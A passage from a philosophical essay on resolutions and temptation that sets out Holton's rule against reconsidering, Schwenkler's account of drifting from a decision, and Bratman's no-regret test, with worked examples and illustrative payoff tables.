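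Her new opinion has raised the probability by only one percentage point. Now suppose the theatregoer also starts at 5%, but has only a 5% chance of wrongly thinking she has found something better than the play. When the quartet seems better to her, the probability that it is better rises to 50%. The calculation assumes that the best option does not depend on what the person values at the time, so it does not help if the diner simply values wine more for an hour.

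Another sign is whether the change comes from the desire she made the resolution to resist. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, describes planning to spend a morning on a paper. A family emergency would give him a good reason to stop, but remembering that he can stream a World Cup match in his office would not. He had to guard against wanting to do something more enjoyable than writing, but he hadn't decided to hold out against his family. People can misjudge this. Someone bored with her work may treat a minor problem at home as an emergency, and she might ask whether she would have left her desk for it on a day when the work was going well.

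It also matters whether the new judgment would outlast the desire. The theatregoer will probably still think tomorrow that the quartet was the better choice, while the diner will probably go back to ranking one glass above two. But each of them has to predict this, and Schwenkler observes that tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them happy. Sometimes they are right. On Holton's explanation, though, the prediction is unreliable, because someone who adjusts her judgment to fit what she expects to do will also expect to keep agreeing with it. The diner would do better to remember what she thought on the mornings after previous dinners. If she has time, she can also look at the question again in half an hour, since a relevant fact will usually still be relevant then.

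Finally, a premise of the resolution may have proved false. The diner's policy assumes that she has work to do and that a second glass would spoil it. If a colleague messages her during dinner to say the work is no longer needed, the first assumption is false, and anyone who reads the message can confirm it. If she instead becomes convinced that she works well after two glasses, she is rejecting the second assumption when nothing has happened except that somebody has offered her wine. This looks like rationalisation, in which a person finds reasons for what she already wants to do and mistakes them for the grounds of her opinion. She can check by asking whether she has learned anything since the morning that would have persuaded her then.

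In a 2015 lecture, Holton examines how moral resolutions protect people against rationalisation. His example is "We don't torture", which George W. Bush used as a statement of fact and Barack Obama as a statement of resolve. Holton notes that people typically frame such resolutions in terms of intentional acts, such as torture, murder or theft. Presumably this helps because it leaves less room to argue that the consequences justify an exception.

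The signs sometimes conflict. The table applies them to four changes, including Holton's case of a person who resolves to go without water for two days.

| What happens | Foreseen? | From the desire she resolved to resist? | Likely to outlast the desire? | Premise false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second glass looks better than working | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The diner decides that she works well after two glasses | Perhaps | Probably | Not if her record is a guide | She thinks so, without new evidence |
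| A colleague says that the work is no longer needed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| After a day without water, thirst is far worse than expected | The thirst, but not its strength | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if she assumed it would be bearable |

The thirsty person's desire is the one she resolved to resist, but she should still reconsider. Its strength is evidence about how badly her experiment is affecting her, and she did not have that evidence when she began.

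### When temptation points to something true

Temptation can also make a person notice a fact that counts against her resolution. Liberman's example is someone who has resolved to go to the gym at 7 a.m. and feels extremely sleepy when the alarm goes off. Her sleepiness is a real reason to stay in bed, though probably a weaker one than her reason to go, and temptation may make it seem stronger than it would on reflection. Liberman contrasts her with a recovering alcoholic who sees a bottle of whiskey. By his own standards he has no reason to drink, but for a moment it seems to him that he does.

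Unlike the alcoholic, the woman in bed cannot dismiss the appearance altogether, because she is right that she is tired. Schwenkler shows a further difficulty using Homer, a character of Holton's who resolves to run every morning. Homer cannot sensibly mean that he will run whatever happens. He might injure his ankle, spend the night looking after sick children, or have a flight so early that he would have to run at four in the morning. Nobody could list all the acceptable exceptions in advance. So when Homer lies in bed thinking that he has a cold, or is sore from yesterday's workout, it is not always easy for him to tell whether the thought is a mere temptation or a good reason to stay there.

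Whether the fact is true and how much it should count are separate questions. Homer may be right about his cold and still give it too much weight. He may also notice only the facts that favour staying in bed. If he thinks of the cold, the rain and his sore legs, but not of how well he felt after running in the rain last week, his beliefs may all be true and the comparison will still mislead him. He could ask whether he would have agreed the evening before to make an exception for a cold like this one. This removes some of the warm bed's influence, but not all of it, because he is still in bed when he imagines his answer.

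When he still can't tell, it matters how much harm each mistake would do. If he stays in bed with a trivial cold, he loses one run and perhaps some confidence in his resolution, but if he runs on an injured ankle, he may be unable to run for weeks. So he has good reason to take a sharp pain seriously on much less evidence than he would need for tiredness, even if he dislikes running and is glad of the excuse.

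### Drifting without a change of mind

All these signs help a person assess a change in her judgment. Schwenkler argues that people can also give in to temptation without such a change, because they never take back or even question their decision. He calls this "temptation to violation" and contrasts it with "temptation to indecision", which leads people to revise what they decided.

His example is the same morning in the office. He has decided to finish the next section of his paper before he teaches at noon. He arrives a little after nine, looks out of the window, answers some emails and goes for coffee. Then he reads a chapter of a new book and writes two rough paragraphs, one of which he later deletes. By 11:05 he has looked further into the literature and consulted a colleague, which leads to a long footnote and some reformatting of the bibliography. With about twenty minutes left before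 class, he has added one paragraph and a footnote. He never decided to stop writing. He told himself it was just a short break, or that the coffee would clear his head.

A person can violate a decision without being able to say when, because a decision often leaves open what he must do to carry it out. Reading a chapter can be part of writing a paper, and so can staring at a bookshelf. Schwenkler says that one cannot pick out the moment at which he violated his decision, since each of these things might have belonged to a productive morning. He compares this to the case of a person who has decided not to drink too much on a night out. One drink is not too much, nor is a second, and she only means to sip the third. Her mistake lies in how she approached the whole evening.

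Schwenkler accepts that the writer in such a case has sometimes secretly abandoned his decision, or never really made it. But the writer may also have cancelled appointments, closed his door and repeatedly caught himself wasting time, which are things people do when they still intend to work. He is not akratic in the usual sense either, because he thinks each thing he does is compatible with getting the paper written.

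It is then puzzling how the writer can be giving in to temptation, which Schwenkler defines as acting from a desire to do what one knows to be contrary to one's decision. Schwenkler answers that the writer does know, in a way, what he is doing. He does not believe that the section is nearly finished. But he avoids thoughts that would make his situation clear, for example by not keeping track of the time, and he cultivates thoughts that justify carrying on. Here the corruption of judgment that Holton describes affects what the person thinks he is doing, but not what he thinks he ought to do.

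Schwenkler concludes that Bratman and Holton both draw temptation too narrowly. Refusing to reconsider cannot help someone who has not begun to reconsider, and someone who expects to finish on time will not anticipate regret. The criticism is fair, but how far it applies depends on how precisely the resolution is specified. The diner can hardly exceed her limit of one glass without noticing, unless she lets people keep topping it up. If she had resolved only not to drink enough to spoil her work, she could have a second glass without thinking that she had broken her policy.

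More specific plans therefore help. The writer can decide to open his document as soon as he arrives, stay off email and check his progress every hour. Schwenkler doubts that any set of rules could remove the problem, because there are countless ways to waste a morning, and very strict rules can make writing so unpleasant that people abandon the rules or rush the work. Even the hourly check takes judgment, since the writer has to decide whether an hour spent on a relevant book puts him behind. But the check does direct his attention to how much he has written. If he has only one new paragraph at half past ten, with half the morning gone, he can see that he is unlikely to finish by noon, however reasonable each of his breaks seemed.

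## Keeping the question closed: Holton's rule

To check for signs of temptation, a person has to consider the case for giving in, which may seem better the longer she considers it. Holton would rather she had a settled tendency not to reconsider a resolution when the desire she made it to resist arises.

### What the rule requires

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton holds that a resolution gives a person a reason not to reconsider it in response to the desires she made it to overcome. Only very unusual circumstances can rationally defeat this reason. If she reconsiders anyway, the fact that she made the resolution becomes one consideration among many.

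Suppose a smoker has resolved to quit today, and a colleague offers her a cigarette. She wants it badly. On Holton's view, she should not reopen the question of whether to smoke, because only the craving she expected is prompting her to. The rule allows her to reconsider for other reasons. If her clinic rang to say that her nicotine patches would not arrive until next week, she could consider whether next week would be a better time to quit.

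Holton worked towards this rule over several years. According to his *Bibliography*, which lists his publications with abstracts, *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999) drew on Bratman to explain when people are too ready to revise their intentions. Holton gave rules of thumb there for revising them, one of which is that a person has grounds to reconsider if she believes that circumstances have changed in a way that defeats the purpose of her intention. By this rule of thumb, someone travelling to a meeting has grounds to reconsider when she hears that it is off, but the smoker has none at eleven o'clock, because a craving doesn't defeat the purpose of giving up.

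In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton gives a partial list of the habits of non-reconsideration that he thinks it is rational to have. He and Ferrero agree that nobody can give a precise list. These rules of thumb may conflict, and Holton calls weighing them an "exercise in practical psychology". How a person should weigh them therefore depends partly on what people are like, such as how easily they persuade themselves that their situation is exceptional.

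### A reason not to think again

Resolutions seem to involve the bootstrapping that Bratman rules out. Holton gives the example of a young, fit smoker who enjoys smoking and whom cigarettes are not going to kill soon. Still, it is in her interest to give up in the near future, and she wants to. Whether she should have her usual cigarette this morning seems to depend on what she has resolved. If she has resolved to give up next week, she has no reason to go without it, but if she has resolved to give up today, it would be unreasonable to smoke it. The cigarette is just as pleasant and just as harmful either way, so the resolution alone seems to have created a reason not to smoke it.

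Holton considers accepting this kind of bootstrapping for resolutions. When people break a resolution, they weaken their capacity to keep others and lose confidence in it, so the smoker's resolution may give her a new reason to refuse. He thinks this effect matters but that it cannot justify the rule in general, because nothing guarantees that the damage will outweigh what she gains by giving in. Someone who has kept her resolutions for years would presumably do little of this damage by smoking one cigarette.

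He relies instead on the difference between reconsidering and revising. A decisive reason not to reopen a question need not be a decisive reason for any particular answer once the question is open. So the young smoker's resolution gives her a reason not to ask whether to smoke this morning, but it does not make this morning's cigarette any worse. Ferrero describes the resolution as defeasibly "entrenching" her original decision. Similarly, a driver who has picked one of two equally good roads has good reason not to choose again at every junction, even though picking that road did not make it the better one.

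Holton accepts that the resolution still affects what it is rational for the smoker to do. To show that this need not make her irrational, he imagines a perverse god who punishes people for doing long division correctly. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or avoid long division whenever possible, which would be inconvenient but rational. Someone who reviews her resolutions and always decides in their favour is like the people who learn to get the answers wrong, while someone who avoids reviewing them is like those who avoid long division. The comparison is imperfect, because people who avoid a sum can often do without the answer, whereas the smoker must either smoke or not, so she has to act on an answer she reached earlier. This seems reasonable if she reached it in better conditions than she is in now.

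A related puzzle concerns akrasia. Bales and Handfield (2021) observe that what looks rational given a person's beliefs and desires can look irrational given their resolution. Since temptation often changes judgment as well as desire, they think the puzzle threatens the authority of resolutions in general. Holton took up the puzzle in *Rational Resolve* (2004), where he accepted that temptation changes people's beliefs, and that these changes are not necessarily irrational. A person who resists temptation then seems to act against what they now believe to be best.

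Holton's solution is that it can be rational for the smoker not to reconsider either what she is going to do or what it would be best to do. If she leaves both questions closed, the change in her belief remains potential. She would judge that smoking was best if she thought about it, but she has not thought about it, so she is not akratic when she refuses. According to notes for a course on moral psychology, Holton (2009) draws the line in the same place in *Strength of Will*. Someone is irrational if she reconsiders, decides that it would be rational to revise her resolution and then keeps it, but not if she never reconsiders, even if she would have reached that conclusion.

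This makes her rationality look fragile, since it could depend on whether she finishes a thought. Holton answers that it is not fragile if reconsidering is a complicated process, and he suggests that people may judge what is best only after forming an intention. On that view, the smoker can notice that the cigarette looks good without having judged that she should smoke it. The answer works better for complicated decisions than for simple ones. Someone wondering whether to abandon a degree has a lot to think through before reaching a judgment, but the smoker may reach hers almost as soon as she sees the packet.

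### When to make an exception

Holton's main exception is the person who resolves, out of curiosity, to go two days without water. Her case is exceptional because her resolution was trivial and her thirst after a day is especially strong, and justifiably so.

The strength of the thirst and the triviality of the vow both seem to matter. A patient who has resolved not to drink before an operation may be just as thirsty, but her resolution protects her from real danger, so she should keep it. If the woman with the trivial vow is only slightly thirsty after three hours, Holton's exception does not yet cover her, although she would lose very little by drinking.

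The rule needs the word "justifiably" because, if a desire could defeat a resolution just by being strong, the rule would fail whenever people most needed it. A smoker's craving can be very strong, but it reflects a habit that the smoker is trying to lose, whereas thirst after a day without water reflects a need that the woman would recognise at any time. However, the person who has the desire is usually the one who must tell the two kinds apart.

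A resolution can also lose its purpose, and the rule of thumb from 1999 applies to such cases. Suppose a man resolves not to eat in restaurants until he has saved the deposit for a flat, and then an aunt leaves him a flat. He may reconsider, even though he has been longing for a restaurant meal for months. Someone who disliked restaurants could see just as well that the man no longer has anything to save for.

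A problem arises when temptation causes the belief that a resolution no longer has a purpose. During a craving, the smoker might decide that her lungs are past saving, so giving up is pointless. Her belief would satisfy Holton's rule of thumb, because he states it in terms of what a person believes. But he also thinks that temptation changes beliefs, so she would do better to require a change that she could point out to someone who does not want a cigarette. The man with the flat could easily do this.

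Holton mentions further exceptions when he discusses agreements to return a favour. He thinks people should normally do their part without considering whether to, but should reconsider if something far more important comes up or if they realise how wrong it would be to go through with it. Presumably the same is true of resolutions. A woman who has resolved to work all evening should not need to consult a rule before taking an injured neighbour to hospital.

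People cannot use the exception for wrongdoing if they do not see that what they have resolved to do is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn resolves to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and then abandons his resolve. According to the abstract of Holton's *Inverse Akrasia and Weakness of Will*, Huck plausibly does show weakness of will, although it is far from clear that he is akratic. This result is uncomfortable because Holton's definition implies that Huck was unreasonable to do what most readers admire him for. It is easier to accept if Huck is being faulted only for how he manages his resolutions. Even so, his case shows that a habit of not reconsidering resolutions can lead a person to persist in doing wrong.

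### How often temptation has to be wrong

Holton justifies the rule on pragmatic grounds. He thinks a way of making decisions is reasonable if people who live by it do better at achieving their long-term goals, and he appeals to research on the benefits of self-control. He adds that he has not explored whether refusing to reconsider is an advantage in general.

Suppose a woman has resolved to work in the evenings, and she is often tempted to stop. Whenever she reopens the question, she stops. If stopping is a mistake, it costs her 5 units of whatever she cares about. If it is right, perhaps because she is ill or too tired to do anything useful, it gains her 8. Let *p* be the proportion of tempting evenings on which stopping is right. Compared with working on, reopening the question gives her an average of

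8*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 5.

This is negative when *p* is below 5/13, about 38%. She therefore does better to keep the question closed even if her tempted judgment is right one evening in three, and even though she gains more from a justified rest than she loses from a wasted evening. The table shows what happens over 100 tempting evenings if she always reopens the question.

| Evenings on which stopping is right | Gains | Losses | Net result |
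|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 450 | −370 |
| 30 | 240 | 350 | −110 |
| 38 | 304 | 310 | −6 |
| 50 | 400 | 250 | +150 |

With these stakes, the diner from the earlier calculation should keep her question closed, because when the second glass seems best, it really is best only about 6% of the time. The theatregoer should reopen hers, because her new opinion is right half the time.

The figure of 38% assumes that reopening always leads to stopping. Suppose instead that when stopping would be a mistake, the woman recognises this half the time and goes on working. Her average loss on those evenings falls from 5 to 2.5, and keeping the question closed is better only while *p* is below 2.5/10.5, or about 24%. So the case for the rule depends heavily on Holton's claim that people who reconsider under temptation usually give in. It also depends on how hard it is to hold out. If reopening always leads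 to stopping, but each refusal to reopen takes 1 unit of effort, the threshold is 4/13, or about 31%.

The same arithmetic applies to exceptions. Suppose that stopping is right on 20 of the 100 evenings. If the woman makes an exception for fever, she might use it on 10 evenings and be right on 9 of them, which gains her 72 units and loses her 5. If she makes an exception for feeling tired, she might use it on 50 evenings and be right on 15, which gains her 120 units but loses her 175. An exception is worth having only if she is right on more than 5/13 of the evenings when she would use it, and temptation will tend to make her think it applies on more evenings.

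All these figures depend on her long-term goals, which are Holton's standard for when giving in is right. Someone who thinks that what a person wants this evening should matter just as much would count the evenings differently.

The policy does not require special loyalty to one's past self. Liberman quotes Brian Hedden, who thinks that rationality concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together at a single time. On his view, if a person knows that her intentions are usually rational and that her urges to reconsider often stem from temptation, she should not reopen deliberation unless she has strong evidence that this case is different. Hedden thus appeals to her evidence where Holton appeals to a good habit.

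Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, agree with Holton that people need a capacity to maintain their intentions, which they call resolve. They discuss both his explanation of why resolve matters and their own, which does not depend on consequences and which Liberman describes as based on virtue. On an account like this, resolve could still be a good quality in someone whose judgment under temptation was right 40% of the time, though the account would presumably still have to explain why the thirsty woman should drink.

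### Following the rule without consulting it

If, as Holton says, deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering, the smoker cannot follow Holton's rule by asking each time whether it applies. He thinks her refusal to reconsider has to be unreflective and come from deeply ingrained habits.

But she can ask the more limited question of whether this is the craving she resolved to resist. She may be able to recognise it, much as someone can recognise a caller's voice without finding out what he wants. If it is, she can stop inquiring. The exceptions are harder, because she cannot tell whether a desire is *justifiably* strong without thinking about its merits. It would help to decide in advance what will count as an exception. The woman who works in the evenings could do this by keeping a thermometer on her desk.

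She also cannot avoid thinking about her resolution. Holton says that someone who forces himself to get up at six every morning and run may eventually do it automatically, and then no longer need will-power. But people usually resolve to stop doing something that is already automatic. A smoker who does not watch herself may light a cigarette before she notices, and she cannot watch for this without thinking about cigarettes. Trying to suppress the thought tends to make people dwell on it more.

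Holton finds a better method in the writings of Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits. Ignatius accepts that evil thoughts come to people from outside, and he thinks the sin begins when a person dwells on such a thought or takes some enjoyment in it. Holton compares this with mental arithmetic. If somebody asks you not to think of the number two, you will almost certainly fail, but if asked not to work out a long multiplication, you can easily comply, because the multiplication takes several steps in a particular order and you can decline to take them. Holton thinks that revising a resolution is usually similar. The smoker may be unable to keep out the thought of a cigarette, but she can refuse to go through the reasoning that would lead her to have one.

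He says he knows of no studies of this. The comparison also depends on how many steps a person must think through before giving up the resolution. Someone who has resolved to stay in her job until she finds another must think about money, references and her rent before she can sensibly resign, and she can stop at any point. The smoker has much less to think through. Liberman quotes an objection by Sarah Paul that bears on cases like the employee's. On Holton's account, Paul says, a tempted person already faces a practical proposal, which seems enough to raise the question of what to do. She adds that once someone tempted by wine has raised the question, the pleasure of drinking it outweighs everything else, so revision will be "well-nigh automatic".

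### An intention to protect an intention

On Holton's later account, a resolution includes both an intention and a second intention that protects it. But if a craving can overcome a smoker's intention not to smoke, it is unclear why it should not also overcome the second intention. Liberman credits this objection to Paul and to John Maier, who remarks that the second intention is "just another intention".

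Liberman thinks the objection needs an argument, because the two intentions concern different things, and wanting a cigarette is not the same as wanting to reconsider. She supplies the principle that if a rational person thinks she has a reason to pursue some end, and only one way to achieve it is rationally permissible, she will think she has an equally strong reason to take that way. For example, someone in Los Angeles who sees a reason to spend a long weekend in New York will see an equally strong reason to buy a plane ticket, because driving would take too long and using a forged ticket would be too risky.

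Liberman then applies the principle to someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts and is tempted by one.

1. Because of the temptation, it seems to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. If she ate it absent-mindedly or against her own intentions, she could not make sense of what she was doing. The only rational way to break her resolution is to intend to eat the doughnut, so she seems to have a reason to intend that.
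3. She cannot rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it. She therefore seems to have a reason to give up her intention not to, and the only rational way to give up that intention is to reconsider it first.
4. But she also intends not to reconsider it. To reconsider while she still had this protective intention would be irrational, just as it would be to drink a second glass of wine while intending not to. So she seems to have a reason to give up the protective intention too, and she must reconsider that intention before she can rationally give it up.

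The apparent reason stays just as strong at every step, so the doughnut tempts her to reopen the second intention as much as the first. A third intention to protect the second would not help, since the same reasoning would apply to it.

Liberman thinks Holton needs something like the first three steps to explain why a tempted person expects to give in. She also thinks he would find it hard to reject the fourth, because he relies on the idea that people feel something is wrong with acting against their own judgment or intentions.

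The argument shows that temptation puts pressure on the protective intention, but whether that intention gives way also depends on what supports it. She may intend to refuse this particular doughnut for little more than the small benefit of going without it, but intend not to reconsider because she knows how such deliberations usually end. In that case, the same pressure could overcome the intention to refuse and leave the protective one in place. Holton can also reply that people who resist out of habit don't go through these steps at all. But then the habit would be protecting the resolution, and it is unclear what the protective intention would add.

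Liberman proposes replacing that intention with a desire not to reconsider, which she thinks can block a temptation that an intention cannot. Presumably this is because people can have conflicting desires without being irrational, so the woman with the doughnut need not give up this desire before reconsidering. But if she can keep the desire while she reconsiders, she can also keep it while she eats the doughnut. To be of any use, the desire would have to be strong enough to compete with her wish to eat the doughnut.

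### Will-power

Holton thinks that people can hold out because they have will-power, which he describes as a distinct faculty or at least a skill. He contrasts his account with two simpler ones. In the first, people always act on their strongest desires. In the second, they act on whichever of their desires and intentions is strongest. According to Henden (2008), many philosophers think will-power needs no special theory because it adds nothing to notions such as strength of desire or intention, and Holton is a recent exception.

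Someone who thinks that people act on their strongest desires can still explain why the smoker might resist a cigarette. She may have a strong desire to be resolute. Or she may believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette and never will if she doesn't, in which case her desire to give up would count directly against smoking it. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe both things, because the later days are often harder than the first and many people succeed only after several attempts. His main objection is that, on this account, keeping a resolution would simply be a matter of one desire outweighing another, when it feels much more like a struggle.

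Holton thinks the effort of keeping a resolution lies in refusing to reconsider it. He compares will-power to a muscle that tires with use but grows stronger with exercise, and he thinks people seldom use all of it. Someone squeezing a handgrip usually lets go when it hurts too much, although he could probably manage a few more seconds for a large sum of money. Similarly, a smoker who gives in has usually decided resisting is too hard, although she could have resisted for longer. So how long she holds out depends on how much she wants to succeed and on how strong her will-power is.

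Some of Holton's evidence comes from relapses. Reformed alcoholics are far more likely to start drinking again when they are depressed, anxious or tired. These states also make it harder to keep other resolutions, such as those about exercise or daytime television. Bad moods make dieters want to eat more but tend to have the opposite effect on people who are not dieting. Holton thinks the simplest explanation is that these states weaken a general ability to keep resolutions, rather than strengthening each desire separately.

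Holton also relied on experiments on ego depletion, the idea that people have a limited supply of self-control and use it up. In one, people who had to eat radishes while chocolates were available gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions during a film squeezed a handgrip for less time afterwards. People who had practised self-control, for example by working on their posture, showed less of this effect, although Holton allowed that they may just have become more confident.

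Holton cautioned that these results do not show that will-power works by blocking reconsideration, and noted that in one experiment making a choice also seemed to be tiring. In his course notes, he added that prior resolutions seem to prevent ego depletion. If so, people who settle a question in advance may need less will-power than those who settle it under temptation.

Later research has been much less favourable. Ferrero noted in his review that new studies had raised doubts, citing one from 2010 in which Veronika Job and colleagues found depletion mainly in people who believed that will-power was limited. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a replication by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. A review that Hagger led in 2010 had put it at about 0.6. In 2021, Kathleen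 Vohs, whose earlier study of depletion in dieters Holton had cited, led a project by 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. It found an effect of 0.06, again not statistically significant.

These projects did not repeat the radish experiment, and a very small effect may exist. But Holton can no longer rely on ego depletion, which was his most direct experimental evidence for a separate faculty. He still has the relapses and the feeling of effort, though people who explain action by the strength of desires and intentions can try to explain those too. The rule about reconsidering survives, since it depends on what usually happens when people reopen their resolutions, whether or not will-power gets tired. Given these replications, the smoker who has refused cigarettes all day has less reason than Holton thought to expect that she will be too worn out to refuse one in the evening.

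Ferrero also objects to Holton's claim, in his account of will-power, that the same skill helps people resist both ordinary and addictive temptation. Refusing to reconsider protects people from a change in judgment, so it is hard to see how it would help an addict whose judgment, on Holton's own account, has not changed. Ferrero concludes that addicts need some other skill. Holton sets aside the addictiveness of cigarettes when he discusses smoking. Keeping the question closed may not be enough for an addicted smoker, because she could light the cigarette without ever reconsidering.

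## Deciding once the question is open: Bratman's test

Holton's rule is no help to the diner once she has reconsidered the second glass of wine and found that tonight she would rather have it than a productive evening. Her habits of reconsideration govern only whether she thinks again, and she already has. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, accepts that refusing to reconsider is often a good strategy, but he disagrees with Holton about how many cases it covers, since tempted people often do reconsider. He therefore has to explain how it could still be rational for the diner to stop at one glass.

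### Why a present ranking normally wins

Bratman treats this as a question about instrumental rationality, meaning rationality relative to what a person currently values, intends and cares about. Whether the diner is right to value wine or work so highly is a separate question. Refusing the wine would fit her policy, but tonight she ranks drinking it higher. Philosophers commonly assume that in such a conflict it is rational to follow the ranking at the time of action, and Bratman thinks this is normally correct.

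His reason is that people normally base their plans on their rankings. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to walk home along the river because she likes it better than going through the market. By five o'clock she would rather see the market, and that way takes no longer. If she treated her plan as a further reason to walk along the river, she would be bootstrapping, because she based the plan only on the river's attractions and would be counting them twice.

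Her plan still makes some difference. Bratman thinks the usefulness of stable plans supports a presumption in favour of following through, even for someone who has reconsidered, as long as she does not distrust the way she formed the plan. He compares the presumption to a burden of proof, which determines who has to make a case but is not itself evidence for either side. So if the woman finds at five o'clock that she likes both routes equally, she should take the river. If she strictly prefers the market, she has met the burden. Taking the river just because she had planned to would then be what Bratman calls "policy worship", after Smart's complaint about rule worship.

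But the diner also strictly prefers having the second glass to sticking to her plan. Unless her ranking differs in some relevant way from the walker's, she too has met the burden and should have the second glass.

### Two theories that Bratman rejects

Bratman (1999) proposed a test for such cases in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. In his example, Ann enjoys fine beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and after dinner she prefers the book again. According to *Resolution and Resolve*, recent philosophical work on resolution mainly concerns whether Ann would be rational to act on her earlier preference.

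In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts sets out two principles that together imply she would not. The first, the standard view, is that what it is rational to do depends on how one ranks the options when one acts. The second, the linking principle, as Holton puts it in his course notes, is that one should not form an intention that one believes one should rationally revise when the time comes.

1. Ann knows that at dinner she will rank a second beer above the book.
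2. By the standard view, it will then be rational for her to abandon a plan to have only one.
3. By the linking principle, she should not adopt a plan that she expects it will be rational to abandon.
4. So she cannot rationally adopt the one-beer plan at all.

Bratman calls this approach sophistication because Ann adjusts her plans to the preferences she predicts she will have. It lets her foresee that her evenings will be spoiled, but she can prevent this only if she can lock up the beer.

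The alternative, which Bratman calls resolution, keeps the linking principle and drops the standard view. If a plan was the best one to adopt, and the person has since received no unexpected information and her basic values haven't changed, she should carry it out whatever she now prefers. McClennen's resolute choice is one such theory. Ann gets her book under such a theory, but Bratman thinks it neglects that people act at particular times and can affect only what happens from then on. It would also commit a person to plans from which she has nothing left to gain, as in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where someone has already collected a large reward for intending to drink something that will make her ill. In his notes, Holton compares a person who is resolute in this sense to a machine locked into its plan.

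### The no-regret condition

Bratman's test looks at what the person will think later. It has two parts:

- if she sticks to her plan, then at plan's end she will be glad that she did;
- if she abandons it, then at plan's end she will wish that she had stuck to it.

When both are true, other things being equal, she should keep to the plan even though she now prefers to abandon it. Hinchman explains "plan's end" as the point after which her attitude to what she did will not change. For the diner, this might be the next morning, when she knows how much work she got done.

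There is already a presumption in favour of her policy. Bratman thinks that knowing she would regret acting on her present ranking can "delegitimize" that ranking, so that it no longer overrides the presumption. Her expected regret is not meant to be an extra reason for refusing the wine. Similarly, if a court presumes a defendant innocent and then finds that the only witness against him is unreliable, the presumption stands, even though the witness's unreliability is no evidence of innocence.

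Bratman also has to explain why someone enjoying dinner tonight should care what she will think tomorrow. He says that planners normally identify with how they will see things later. The diner adopted her policy for the sake of an evening's work and its results, and she thinks of the person who will have those results as herself. This will not persuade a diner who cares little about tomorrow, but such a diner probably wouldn't have adopted the policy.

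Invented figures show how the test works. Suppose the diner values the two options as follows.

| When | One glass | Two glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Before dinner | 8 | 5 |
| At the table | 6 | 7 |
| Next morning | 8 | 4 |

At the table, she rates drinking a second glass 7 and stopping at one 6. But she knows that in the morning, whichever she has done, she will rate stopping at one 8 and drinking the second 4. She will be glad if she stops and sorry if she doesn't, so stopping passes both parts of the test, and she should stop.

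The test depends only on which option she will prefer at plan's end, not on how strongly she will prefer it or which option has the higher total. One glass has the higher total here, 22 to 16. If she valued the second glass at 16 while she was at the table, two glasses would have the higher total, 25 to 22, but she would still pass the test because she would still be sorry in the morning. Only the words "other things being equal" leave room for an enormous attraction tonight to outweigh a mild regret tomorrow.

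If the last row is instead 5 for one glass and 7 for two, she will regret stopping at one glass and won't regret having the second. She may have always overrated these evenings of work, and on most mornings remember the company better than anything she wrote. Her ranking at the table then keeps its normal priority, and she should have the second glass. The same is true if she will be indifferent in the morning, with both options at 6.

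In these versions, either both parts of the test hold or both fail. One part can hold while the other fails only if what she thinks in the morning depends on what she did the night before. The table therefore gives two sets of morning figures, with the value of one glass first.

| Morning figures if she stopped | Morning figures if she went on | Glad to have stopped? | Sorry to have gone on? | At the table she should |
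|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 8 to 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | No | No | Have the wine |
| 8 to 4 | 4 to 8 | Yes | No | Have the wine |
| 4 to 8 | 8 to 4 | No | Yes | Have the wine |

In the third row she is later happy with whichever choice she made, and in the fourth she is unhappy with whichever she made. Neither attitude consistently counts against the second glass, so the choice depends on her preference at dinner.

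### Agential authority

In 2005, Bratman gave a second argument for stopping, which does not mention regret. People have many passing inclinations, and only some of their attitudes settle where they stand on a question. Bratman says that these attitudes have agential authority, and that what it is rational for a person to do, all things considered, depends on them. A present ranking normally takes priority because it normally has this authority, so he asks where the authority comes from.

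Bratman's answer relies on his account of valuing. To value something, he thinks, is normally to have a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration when reasoning about what to do. Someone who values her friendships will give them weight when she chooses a job, plans a holiday or answers the telephone. Valuing them therefore helps to organise her thinking and actions over many years. Bratman adds, in the spirit of John Locke's theory of personal identity, that such connections help to make her the same person throughout. He thinks attitudes have authority largely because they organise a person's thinking and actions in this way.

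By contrast, when the diner values a second glass *just this once*, she intends to give the wine more weight in her reasoning tonight, and that intention organises nothing beyond tonight. Her one-glass policy covers all her dinners and connects them with the work she does afterwards. So the policy has the better claim to represent where she stands, and she may be rational to follow it.

The argument favours lasting attitudes over brief ones, and sometimes the brief attitude is the better one. Imagine a man whose policy for thirty years has been never to apologise. After a quarrel with his daughter he finds that, just this once, he values making peace more. His policy has organised far more of his life than this one impulse, so by Bratman's reasoning it would seem to have more authority. Bratman can reply that he is discussing only instrumental rationality, and that calling the man's policy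 bad is a different sort of criticism. He also claims only that following such a policy *may* be rational. Still, most people would want the man to be able to think "this matters more to me" without acting against himself.

Bratman's two arguments support the same conclusion about the diner but can support different conclusions in other cases. A smoker with a firm policy against smoking may not regret one cigarette the next morning, because one cigarette does her no noticeable harm. She fails the no-regret test, although her policy has more authority than her passing wish. Now suppose someone with no general policy about drinking resolves at breakfast to have only one drink at tonight's party. She may be sure that she would regret having more, and so pass the no-regret test, but a resolution that covers one evening organises too little of her life to have much authority. Bratman deferred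 the question of how the two arguments interact.

Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, criticises the appeal to authority for a different reason, saying that Bratman seems to explain things in the wrong order. When the diner adopts her policy, she presumes that she can guide what she does at dinner. An account of stability should explain this presumption, which she might make even if she turned out to lack this authority. But an account of agential authority explains only what makes a person really in charge of what she does.

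### From one evening to self-governance

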